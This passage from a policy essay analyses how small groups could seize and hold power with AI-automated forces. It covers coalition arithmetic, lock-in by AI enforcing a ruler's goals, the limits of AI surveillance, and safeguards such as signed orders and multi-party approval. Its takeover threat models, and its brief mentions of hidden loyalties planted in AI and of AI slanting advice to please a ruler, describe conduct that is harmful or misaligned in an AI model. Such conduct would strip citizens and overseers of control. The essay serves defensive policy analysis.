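| Minister, general and company head | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The group of four cannot last, because any three of them could expel the fourth and then stay together. In the model, members share power in proportion to their strength, so each prefers the weakest partners who are strong enough to win. The spy chief would hold 3/12 of the power alongside the minister and the general, but only 3/13 if the company head replaced the general. The minister and the general also get their largest shares in the trio with the spy chief, so these three expel the company head, although he is the strongest of the four.

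The others would have to remove even a fourth member with strength 10. He would be stronger than any two of them but weaker than all three together, and none of them could safely share power with him afterwards. Stalin's heirs faced something similar in 1953. Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police, was the most dangerous of them, and the others arrested him with the army's help within four months of Stalin's death.

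Whether a ruling group lasts also depends on its size. If the members are nearly equal in strength, a group of three or seven can last. A group of ten cannot, because seven members could expel the other three and stay together. A group of seven is safe because an expulsion would take at least four members, and the four, five or six who remained would then break up.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each member's strength is fixed and known to all, and a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. The stronger side always wins and loses nothing in the fight. Expelled members never return, and the winners do not gain their strength. Members care only about their own share of power and foresee every later expulsion. Friendship, family and shared belief play no part, although they can hold a real group together.

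### When strength is a set of credentials

In a group that commanded automated force, each partner's strength would depend on the machines that obey his credentials and any access he has to the developer that updates them. Suppose three partners have 1,200 machines, of which 300 answer to a spy chief, 400 to a minister and 500 to a general. The general could overpower both partners together and rule alone if he secretly took over 101 of their machines, added 201 new ones, or installed a software update that made his own more than 40 per cent more effective. A general with human soldiers can seldom enlarge his army that much overnight.

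Partners might not notice such a change, so each would have to act on a guess about the others' strength. A coalition's strength might also differ from the sum of its members' strengths. If one partner has a master key that overrides all the other keys, he alone commands all 1,200 machines. If orders require a password split between two people, neither can command any machines without the other, but together they command all of them.

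The winners could also take over the loser's machines. If the spy chief and the minister expel the general and divide his 500 machines so that each has 600, neither has a majority and both can stay. Expelling the strongest partner was too dangerous in the original model, but here it looks attractive to the other two. The spy chief must trust the minister to hand over his share of 300, though, and the minister could keep those machines.

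Rome had two famous trios of rulers. Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus cooperated until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war within about four years, which is consistent with the model. In the second trio, Octavian persuaded the legions of his partner Lepidus to desert to him in 36 BC, and Lepidus lost his share of power. Five years later, Octavian defeated the third member, Mark Antony, at Actium with a much larger army than he had started with. Two cases prove little, but the second shows how taking over an opponent's forces can break up a trio that might otherwise have lasted.

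### Allies with no work left to do

Davidson and colleagues think that a coup leader who later replaced even his closest allies with AI would hold an unprecedented concentration of power, which could lead to atrocities. They do not examine how the allies would respond.

Suppose a minister's work is worth 10 a year to the ruler, who pays him 4. There is also a 2 per cent chance each year that he will overthrow the ruler, a loss the ruler values at 100, so the expected loss is 2 a year. Keeping the minister is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so he stays. If AI can do the same work for almost nothing, keeping him leaves the ruler about 6 a year worse off than replacing him. His only remaining protection is the damage he could do if the ruler tried to remove him.

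A ruler without human supporters would also be freer to act. In the AXRP interview, Davidson pointed out that leaders who seize power need an ideology or justification that their supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can act.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. If machines had removed the threat from the masses, insiders would be the main threat left, and by this reasoning the ruler would try to take power from them.

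Purges have usually created new dangers for the ruler who ordered them. Genrikh Yagoda prepared the first of Stalin's show trials. Nikolai Yezhov then took over the secret police and arrested Yagoda, and Beria later replaced Yezhov. Stalin had both Yagoda and Yezhov shot, but each purge left its organiser in charge of the secret police. If machines carried out the arrests and stayed loyal, they would not become the ruler's next rival, but the technicians who ran them might.

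### Why partners might strike first

An ally who expects the ruler to discard him has reason to act while he still can, as does a general whose division is about to be automated. In Uganda, Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote in January 1971, while Obote was trying to remove him from his military command.

Members of a ruling group have the strongest temptation to turn on each other when they cannot divide command of the machines. Suppose two partners each hold a master key that can lock the other out. Sharing power is worth 5 to each, ruling alone is worth 10, and being locked out is worth 0. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning, but damage from the fight lowers the average payoff from 5 to 4. A partner who expects the other to wait does better by striking, which yields 10 instead of 5. A partner who expects the other to strike also does better by striking, which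 yields 4 on average instead of 0. Both therefore strike and average 4 each, although sharing would have given each of them 5.

A partner who could retaliate would be safer. If each also had his own machines guarding the main data centre, with orders to wreck it if anyone locked him out, striking first might be worth only 3 and a simultaneous strike only 2. Each would then do better to wait if he thought the other was more likely than not to wait. Their partnership would depend on both continuing to believe that the other would probably wait, and a single unexplained software update could destroy that belief. Requiring several people to approve each order would also reduce the temptation, because no one could strike alone.

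The arguments that a ruler would discard his allies and that his partners would strike first both imply that the group will shrink, but at different times. A ruler who can choose his moment will wait until the machines are ready. Frightened partners will act sooner, perhaps while human soldiers can still decide the outcome. An early split could therefore give the regime's opponents their best chance.

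Small ruling groups can last. After Beria's arrest, most losers of Soviet leadership struggles survived, and Nikita Khrushchev retired on a pension when his colleagues removed him in 1964. But Soviet leaders settled these disputes through committees of a party with millions of members, whose officials noticed who had support and carried out the decisions. A few people ruling with AI would have no such organization unless they chose to keep one.

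*AGI and Lock-in*, a paper published by Forethought, suggests that people who disagree could together design an AI system that embodies a compromise and give it enough military power to enforce the agreement. This would answer Svolik's objection that no authority stands above a dictatorship's leaders to enforce their agreements. Members of a ruling group would first have to be confident that none of them had planted a hidden loyalty in the system. They would also need to agree on who could update it, since that person could change the agreement. If nobody could update it, the group would no longer control the military force it relied on.

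### A ruler on his own

If one person wins the power struggle, he no longer has partners who could take turns giving the machines orders while he sleeps. He has to leave standing instructions or let an AI decide when to wake him, so his safety each night depends partly on the AI's judgement.

Illness would be hard to plan for if a ruler relied on machines to guard him. On 1 March 1953 Stalin stayed in his rooms all day. His guards were afraid to disturb him until late in the evening, when one of them found him on the floor after a stroke, and doctors did not arrive until the next morning. Machines with strict orders to admit nobody might have kept the doctors out altogether. A ruler could instruct his machines to obey a deputy if they received no message from him for a set time. But a limit of one day would let the deputy take over by cutting the ruler's communications for a day, while a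 limit of a month could leave the country without a commander for that long after a stroke.

Naming a successor has its own danger, because the successor gains from the ruler's early death. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. Refusing to name anyone avoids it but invites a fight over the succession as soon as the ruler looks unwell.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate the risks of coup and revolution partly from the leader's health. A ruler's illness matters to his supporters because they expect him to reward them only while he lives. In the earlier example, a ruler kept each of his 1,000 supporters loyal for about 9,200 coins a year when they expected him to last another ten years. If they knew he had only this year and the next, he would have to pay each of them about 50,000 a year to match his rival's offer. A ruler whose guards were all machines would avoid that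 expense, but if he fell ill, any remaining partner would still have more reason to move against him.

He would also have nobody with the standing to tell him he was wrong. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that advanced AI would make leaders' mistakes much rarer, because the AI could forecast further ahead and model complex systems more accurately. That would help him avoid factual mistakes if the AI did not slant its advice to please him, but it would not correct a cruel or foolish aim.

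*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because most fall before old age can remove them. A simple calculation gives a similar result. A ruler with 30 years to live and a 5 per cent chance of overthrow each year would last nearly 16 years on average, or 20 if he never aged. If automated guards cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, he would last 26 years on average, or 100 if he never aged. Longer life would therefore extend a ruler's time in power most if machines already protected him from his colleagues.

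### Ruling after death

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten and gave one of his buildings a name meaning "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion returned, and later Egyptians demolished many of his monuments. A Forethought paper uses him as an example of a ruler who might have made his changes permanent if he could have enforced them. According to the paper, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

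*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a ruler might avoid this. He would write a constitution, train an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AI authority over the military and police robots. A stored copy of the original AI would be reloaded from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted from it, as if the framers of the American Constitution could still be asked what they meant. Forethought also imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

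A Politburo made up of AI copies of Stalin might not be harmonious. If each copy inherited his wish to be in charge, the copies would be rivals, each as suspicious as he was and as skilled at purges. They would cooperate only if they all wanted the same outcome, such as the survival of his state, and did not mind which of them ran it. An AI designed to cooperate in this way would be much more useful to a dying ruler than a faithful copy of him.

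A regime could make itself permanent in stages. It could secure power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 90 per cent chance of success, the regime would have a 73 per cent chance of completing all three and lasting 70 years. If each had a 60 per cent chance, that would fall to 22 per cent. The argument is plausible for a regime that has already made itself very secure, but it is little help in estimating how likely any regime is to get that far.

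In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of the argument. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly if they neglect it. *AGI and Lock-in* replies in part that an AI could check itself against stored copies, which a city cannot do. But its case is strongest for a society willing to give up growth and new technology, and it concedes that nobody has ruled out every possible source of drift.

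Even an AI that never drifted from a dead ruler's goals would face situations he had not foreseen, such as a new disease or an enemy's new weapon. If a living person can tell it what to do, that person is the ruler's successor, and others will fight for the position. If nobody can, then no one can correct the AI when it misinterprets the ruler's wishes, not even the people who want his regime to survive.

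## Using force compared with governing a country

A regime that lasts for decades has to deal with epidemics, failed harvests and broken water mains as well as mutinies. Many rulers have been good at crushing revolts but bad at providing basic services. Obedient armed machines can guard a palace or close a parliament, but to collect taxes, supply cities, settle lawsuits and plan power stations, a ruler also needs accurate information about millions of people and a way to get things done in every town.

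### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in his 1984 article *The Autonomous Power of the State*. Despotic power is what a state's rulers can do without regularly negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout the country. Mann illustrated despotic power with a queen who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed, provided the victim is close at hand. One example he gave of infrastructural power was taxing income at source, which governments could not do before the middle of the nineteenth century.

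| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak despotic power | Medieval European kingdoms | Western democracies |
| Strong despotic power | Ancient empires such as Rome | The Soviet Union |

An automated force mainly adds despotic power, which lets a ruler ignore people he used to bargain with. Governing also requires administrative work that force cannot do, such as working out how much tax a factory owes.

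An estimate that a dozen people could command a state's fully automated force of 200,000 would depend on how well machines can patrol, guard and shoot. It would not measure how well they can teach, nurse or judge. If the same state has two million civilian posts, 5 per cent of that work still needs people, and one person can oversee 100 automated posts, the staffing formula gives 119,000 people, made up of 100,000 to do the remaining work and 19,000 to oversee the machines.

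Governing a country also requires more accuracy than using force. A force can keep order with a few standard responses, such as blocking a road, and it succeeds if it frightens nearly everyone, but a hospital has to treat each patient for the right disease.

### What frightened people hide

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a dictator represses people, the less he can tell whether they support him, because critics keep quiet and plotters flatter him. Loyal subjects suffer too, because they cannot prove they are sincere. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore buy support as well as using fear.

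Suppose 40 per cent of a population supports the ruler, and nine in ten of the rest tell pollsters they do. A poll will show 94 per cent support. If real support falls to 20 per cent, the poll will show 92 per cent, and the ruler will probably not notice the difference.

The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, cites East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as cases where hidden anger surprised the regime. He notes that authoritarian governments run private opinion polls for officials and set up petition systems because they want to know what people think without letting people find out what others think. Self-censorship is common where speaking openly is risky. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports that 90.4 per cent of 523 Chinese social media users surveyed admitted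 to some self-censorship.

Harari now warns dictators about AI, but in 2018 he argued that it might help them govern by letting them gather and analyse all information in one place. Farrell and two colleagues replied in *Foreign Affairs* that AI would only learn from the bad data dictators already have. Neither side had tested its claim.

### Eddie Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested this using 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023), the posts dated from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor much of what people wrote about it, so Yang could treat them as fairly honest. He then scored each post's sensitivity with a censorship model that a Chinese social media company uses.

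In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang simulated how the data would change if users hid or falsified their views at different levels of repression, and measured how well AI trained on that data could censor. He reports that accuracy fell as repression rose. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the drop was larger in a crisis, when people stop pretending. The AI then encounters opinions that were missing from its training data, just when the ruler most needs it to recognise them.

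Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped, Farrell explains. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, outside the censors' reach, improved accuracy significantly, but according to Pluralistic the AI still did much worse than one with honest data. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, conclude that open debate in democracies helps autocracies build repressive AI. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks the help is limited because people inside China use coded slang that rarely appears on foreign platforms. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes dissidents can stay ahead of AI censorship, advises Chinese users abroad to write plainly so that censors cannot learn the codes from them.

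Yang's experiment simulated fear instead of observing it. Weibo's users had lived with censorship for years before the pandemic, so even the posts he treated as honest were probably somewhat guarded, and the real loss of information may be larger than he measured. But he studied how well AI finds posts that censors would delete, which is a narrower skill than understanding a country. A newer model trained on much of the world's uncensored writing would also start with some of the advantage that the Twitter posts gave Yang's.

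A ruler's own propaganda can also distort his AI's answers. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave more Beijing-friendly answers than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 examples, it called China democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. A ruler who asked such a system what was wrong with his government would get answers shaped by his own propaganda.

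However, the Harvard economist David Yang reported in *AI-tocracy*, a talk based on Chinese government contracts for facial recognition, that local unrest led officials to buy more AI for public security and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Cameras help the police identify people who have already protested, even if nobody states an honest opinion. AI censorship can also be useful even when it is inaccurate. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a paper also called *AI-tocracy*, found that one company's automated system often disagreed with human censors, and that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

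### The calibration dilemma

Even an AI with good data needs a threshold for flagging people, which a disloyal engineer could raise to hide a plot. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (April 2026), by L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie (Jason) Lian, calls the ruler's choice of threshold the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". This dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare.

Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the ruler. An AI detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

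| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 |

The AI gives the police about 101,000 names. Only one in 102 belongs to a plotter, even though the AI classifies 99 people in 100 correctly. If the police arrest everyone on the list, about 100,000 families will have a grievance.

The ruler can have people check the list first, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* warns that this removes the speed that made AI attractive. The delay need not be serious. If each check took one analyst a full day, 400 analysts, a tiny fraction of the Stasi's staff, could finish in a year. But the ruler would need to repeat the scan, since people can join a plot at any time, and would need 400 analysts instead of a dozen.

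Chinese censorship already combines machines and people in this way. Law reports that AI filters posts first and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. It is unclear whether this has saved money. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion.

China's pandemic health codes show how a threshold can fail as a tool of government. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, when a scandal at rural banks in Henan province led depositors to plan a protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling, so a system meant to identify people who might be infected was marking protesters instead. That November, protests against pandemic controls spread across the country, and Beijing abandoned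 most of the controls on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

### What better AI could and could not fix

The arithmetic of rare events depends on the false-alarm rate, which a better AI system can lower. If the rate in the example fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the police would get about 1,000 false names alongside the 990 real ones, and about half of the people they investigated would be plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they argue that better AI can only move the trade-off elsewhere because no amount of computing power changes this arithmetic.

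A second AI could also re-examine everyone on the first list. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first AI's, it would leave 980 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. A third such check would leave 970 plotters and about 10 innocent people. In practice the mistakes would overlap. A man who buys a second phone, travels to the border at night and deletes his messages may be having an affair rather than plotting, but each AI would probably flag him for the same reasons.

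The argument that people adapt is more convincing. Once plotters know that the AI looks for deleted messages, they will stop deleting them or meet in person. More capable AI would find subtler signs, but it could not learn much about a conversation between two people in a field without their phones.

How much people's insincerity matters to a ruler depends on what he wants to know. Sales figures can show him where flour is running short, and people have little reason to disguise how much bread they buy. Getting officials to report honestly has often been harder. In China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the 1958 harvest, the state took grain according to the false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Satellites and AI that measured the crops directly would have exposed the exaggeration if Mao had wanted to know the truth. Better AI would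 therefore probably help a ruler supply the country sooner than it would help him judge its loyalty.

A ruler with an automated force would also need to know less about his people. In Wintrobe's account, a dictator fears a surprise revolt because his soldiers may not suppress it. In Iran, cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not stop millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. The government survived by having its forces and foreign militias shoot protesters, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* puts the possible death toll above 30,000. If machines did the shooting, a ruler could stay in power even after completely misjudging his people.

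### Plans to automate the civil service

A few governments hope to automate part of their administration. The most ambitious is the United Arab Emirates, which plans to move half of federal operations to AI agents within two years. When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the plan in April 2026, he spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office.

Most of the work since then has been preparation. *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that more than 300 officials from 50 federal bodies attended a first workshop. At another in August, a senior official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on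 which ministries can run agents. Seventeen partners joined the platform, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

The government's first four agents handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to the Dubai Media Office. Tax auditing is infrastructural power in Mann's sense, so the programme is not trivial. But the cabinet decided to train 80,000 federal employees to work with AI, which suggests it expects to keep them. Moving half of a government's operations to AI would also not necessarily halve the number of people it needs, since officials may still have to approve what the agents prepare.

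Russia has moved more slowly than its digital development minister's claim about replacing half of officials suggests. Belkin (2026) reported for the state broadcaster's news site that the office serving the cabinet had 40 AI services by October 2026. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko has a microphone that records meetings and produces draft minutes. He claims AI has raised the office's efficiency by a double-digit percentage, according to CNews (2026).

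The finance minister said that month that AI might reduce the number of state employees (Life.ru, 2026), and a deputy speaker of parliament proposed cutting the number of officials by a third. Ananyeva (2026) reported the proposal and recalled that the president's spokesman had said technology could not replace the human touch. Using AI to draft minutes is useful, but it has not taken away any minister's ability to stall.

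Judging and lawmaking are further from automation. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, mentions a Colombian judge who used AI to help with a ruling in 2023 and a Brazilian law from the same year that AI wrote entirely. The judge still signed the ruling, and elected politicians passed the law. Schneier and Sanders expected governments to use AI more but did not expect it to govern alone soon.

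AI's lack of skill may not be the main obstacle for long, since the best AI can already do much of officials' desk work. Censorship could be a more lasting obstacle. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that she once asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. The answer touched on Mao, and the system deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. Molly Roberts, whom Truex interviewed with Pan, found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A ruler who used such a system in his courts would have to let it discuss subjects he forbids everyone else to mention.

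### Revenue without taxpayers

Rulers have also depended on their subjects for money. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that capable AI and humanoid robots could end this dependence, because a country's output and military strength would no longer rely on its population. The rich and powerful would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support people who had lost their jobs. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

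Suppose schools cost a treasury 5 billion coins a year, and their former pupils pay 8 billion more a year in taxes because of their education. Even a ruler who doesn't care about children will keep the schools open. If machines take over so much work that educated people pay only 4 billion more, the schools lose him 1 billion a year, and he will close them unless he has some other reason to keep them.

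Oil states are a rough precedent. A government that lives on oil can keep taxes low, buy off its critics and pay for a large security service. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, having followed individual countries over much longer periods and found little sign that governments became more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Some states may have been poor and undemocratic before anyone found oil, and Norway was a democracy long before its oil boom and remained one.

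Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had previously owned. If they are right, income from AI would free a ruler only if he controlled it. That income now goes mostly to private companies, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. A ruler elsewhere would have few such companies to tax, and a ruler who had them would depend on a handful of very large taxpayers instead of millions of small ones. Selling AI also requires customers, so a country whose people had lost their incomes would have to export it or use the machines to produce what the ruler wanted directly.

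Oil income has not made rulers fully independent of their subjects. When revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah promised his people around $130 billion in housing, jobs and higher pay. He did not need their taxes, but he still had reason to fear a revolt. AI income combined with an automated force would remove both motives for generosity.

### Ruling badly and keeping the officials

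A ruler might not care how well the country runs. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than 30 years while its roads and public services fell apart, and he lost power in 1997 partly because his unpaid soldiers would not fight the rebels. An automated army would need no wages, so bad government would be less likely to lead to defeat. The army would still need electricity, spare parts and fuel, but a ruler could let schools and hospitals collapse as long as he kept one power grid, a port and a few factories working.

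Most rulers would want to do more than use force. The political scientist Jennifer Lind, whom Tech Policy Press interviewed about her book *Autocracy 2.0*, uses the term "smart authoritarianism" for China's attempt to keep political control while limiting the damage that repression does to the economy. This approach takes a large staff. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that control in China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, and that protests have kept increasing despite the surveillance. They worry more about governments that never had such a network and can now buy part of it ready-made.

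A ruler could automate his enforcers and leave the tax inspectors, engineers and judges in their jobs. He would still need these officials to govern, but he would be much safer than a dictator with a human army, because they could not overthrow him by force. In the terms of selectorate theory, they would be employees and no longer part of his winning coalition, the group whose support keeps him in power. They could still cost him money by working slowly or leaving, so he would have to pay them a reasonable wage, but he would not have to share power with them.

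Officials have occasionally defeated a coup by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin without a fight and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. A general strike also shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. A plotter may therefore have to govern sooner than the Forethought argument suggests, and guns alone would not have helped Kapp run a ministry. If software had handled half of the government's work, as the UAE plans, he would have needed only the passwords to run that half.

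## Dividing command over automated forces

A plotter who controlled an automated army would be far more dangerous than one who controlled an automated tax office. A small group could therefore seize a state with automated forces more easily if fewer other people had to approve before those forces acted.

### How a few posts come to control an army

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), a Forethought paper, describes an army as a chain in which each level turns an order into smaller orders for the level below. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship, prepare a landing craft and fire at a particular target. Soldiers normally obey, but someone at each level can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top, whether the result of a plot, a hack or a mistake, therefore seldom reaches the whole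 army.

Machines that reliably follow orders remove the protection that human subordinates provide, one level of command at a time. A pilot can already direct several drones flying beside his aircraft, which replace other pilots who might have objected to an order. Torges expects the next step to be a lead drone that receives a general objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out what each drone in the swarm should do. If machines also replace the people at each level above, only the person at the top is left, and whoever controls that post controls the whole force.

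The danger grows well before that point. Suppose an army has 1,000 equal units, and any 300 can take the capital. A plotter approaches every commander, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining him.

| Commanders | Units under each | Commanders he needs | Chance that he gets 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 | about 1 in 40 million |
| 20 | 50 | 6 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 7% |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 19% |
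| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Splitting command between two people is less safe than leaving it with one, because either can deliver enough units and the plotter has two people to try. The figure for 100 commanders is far too low for a real army, where officers join when they see others joining. But the plotter would still have to win over several commanders at the start, and any of them could report him. The same arithmetic applies to a hacker with a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each command post.

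In nuclear states, very few people have long controlled overwhelming force. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from these states' experience, which he calls integrity of command, containment and soundness of command.

### Making sure an order is genuine

Integrity of command means that a force acts only on orders from someone entitled to give them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, where allied troops might have seized them. The lock interrupts the weapon's arming circuit until somebody enters the right code, and later versions shut the weapon down after a few wrong attempts. In land-based missile crews, two officers authenticate a launch order by comparing its codes with codes kept in a locked safe. Both officers then have to operate their launch switches together, because the switches are too far apart for one person to reach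 both.

Most of the controls on nuclear weapons would carry over to drones. A digital signature lets a machine check in a fraction of a second that an order came from the holder of a particular key. But a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life, while a police robot might act hundreds of times a day, too often for anyone to enter a code each time. An army could instead sign each mission, specifying an area, the permitted actions and an expiry time after which the robot returns to its depot. Machines that accepted only signed orders would also ignore a plotter's radio announcement that the army was behind him.

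A signature shows who sent an order, though, not whether the order is lawful or sensible. Fersen (2026) points out in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht*, a German commentary on nuclear weapons, that a launch officer can carry out an authentic order that rests on a false picture of events. A president planning a coup would have the genuine key. Integrity of command would even help him, because no opponent could send his machines a false order to stop.

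### Limiting what one post can reach

Containment limits how much of a force one compromised post can control, and avoids weaknesses shared by the whole force. The United States organises its land-based missiles in squadrons of 50, each with five underground launch centres. Each centre is mainly responsible for ten missiles, and a prompt launch requires commands from two centres. If only one sends the command, the missiles wait for a period in which the other centres can cancel it. Submarines and bombers have separate crews and equipment, so a flaw in the missiles' electronics would not affect them.

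For drones, containment would mean that each command post's key worked only on its own machines. Armies have good military reasons to want shared control instead. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how Ukraine coordinates about 400 types of drone through one system called Delta. In the United States, by contrast, each service and each drone maker is building its own software. The analysts want the American military to own one common layer that can direct any approved drone, so that an army reconnaissance drone could call in a closer navy weapon. They compare the software's strategic importance to that of the nuclear arsenal, but none of their five principles for building it limits how much of the force one user could command.

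Operators can share a system without sharing control of every machine. They could all see the same map while each one's key moved only his own machines, and an order involving two units could require a signature from each. This would slow down some attacks. The safeguard would fail if the system's administrators could issue themselves new keys.

A limit on the size of each order would not be enough. If any order involving more than 50 armed robots needed a second approval, a plotter could issue ten orders for 50 robots each. The limit would have to include all the machines already operating in an area under one person's orders. Nuclear planners hardly had this problem, because even a single launch would be a catastrophe.

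Nobody knows in advance what share of an automated army would be needed to seize power. Davidson has suggested that a tenth might be enough if the rest had instructions to stand still during a constitutional crisis. Whether dividing command prevents a takeover therefore depends on what the other machines do as well as on the size of each group.

### Questioning an order from the top

Soundness of command is a check on orders that are genuine but should not be carried out. Torges suggests requiring more than one party to approve any use of a decisive force, or letting machines lower in the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality, as in proposals for law-following AI.

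Nuclear history offers much weaker precedents for dividing command than for the other safeguards. American doctrine defines nuclear command as authority that the president exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The two officers in an American launch centre have to agree that the order is authentic, but nobody asks them whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

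In 1983 a Soviet computer system wrongly reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to alert his superiors. This is the best-known case of human judgement preventing a disaster. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that Petrov is the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop". But the Soviet Union had not put him there to overrule the computer, and a reliable machine in his place would have passed on the warning.

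Designers of automated forces could split a signing key among five officials so that a valid signature requires any three of them. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an illegal order and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Approval needed | Chance that an illegal order goes through | Chance that a proper order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
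| Three out of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Against both dangers, requiring three of five officials to agree is safer than relying on a single commander, but only if the officials decide independently. They would not if one person had appointed them all or the same AI adviser had briefed them all.

The rule also takes time. Sending 500 armed robots to a parliament can wait twenty minutes for three signatures, but shooting down a missile cannot, so armies would have to approve some defensive actions in advance. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outrun human authentication, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza in practice only confirmed that the target was male, according to *The Autonomous Conductor?* from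 Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group. Five officials who gave each request 20 seconds would add very little protection.

Police robots need a different arrangement because most of their work is minor and urgent, and requiring several signatures to stop a car would be impractical. The requirement could instead apply to unusual concentrations of robots, such as more than 50 armed ones within a kilometre of parliament, with parliament's presiding officer as one of the required signatories.

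### If the head of state wants the limits removed

Davidson and colleagues recommend several limits of this kind for military AI, but they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. Some would be much harder to remove than others.

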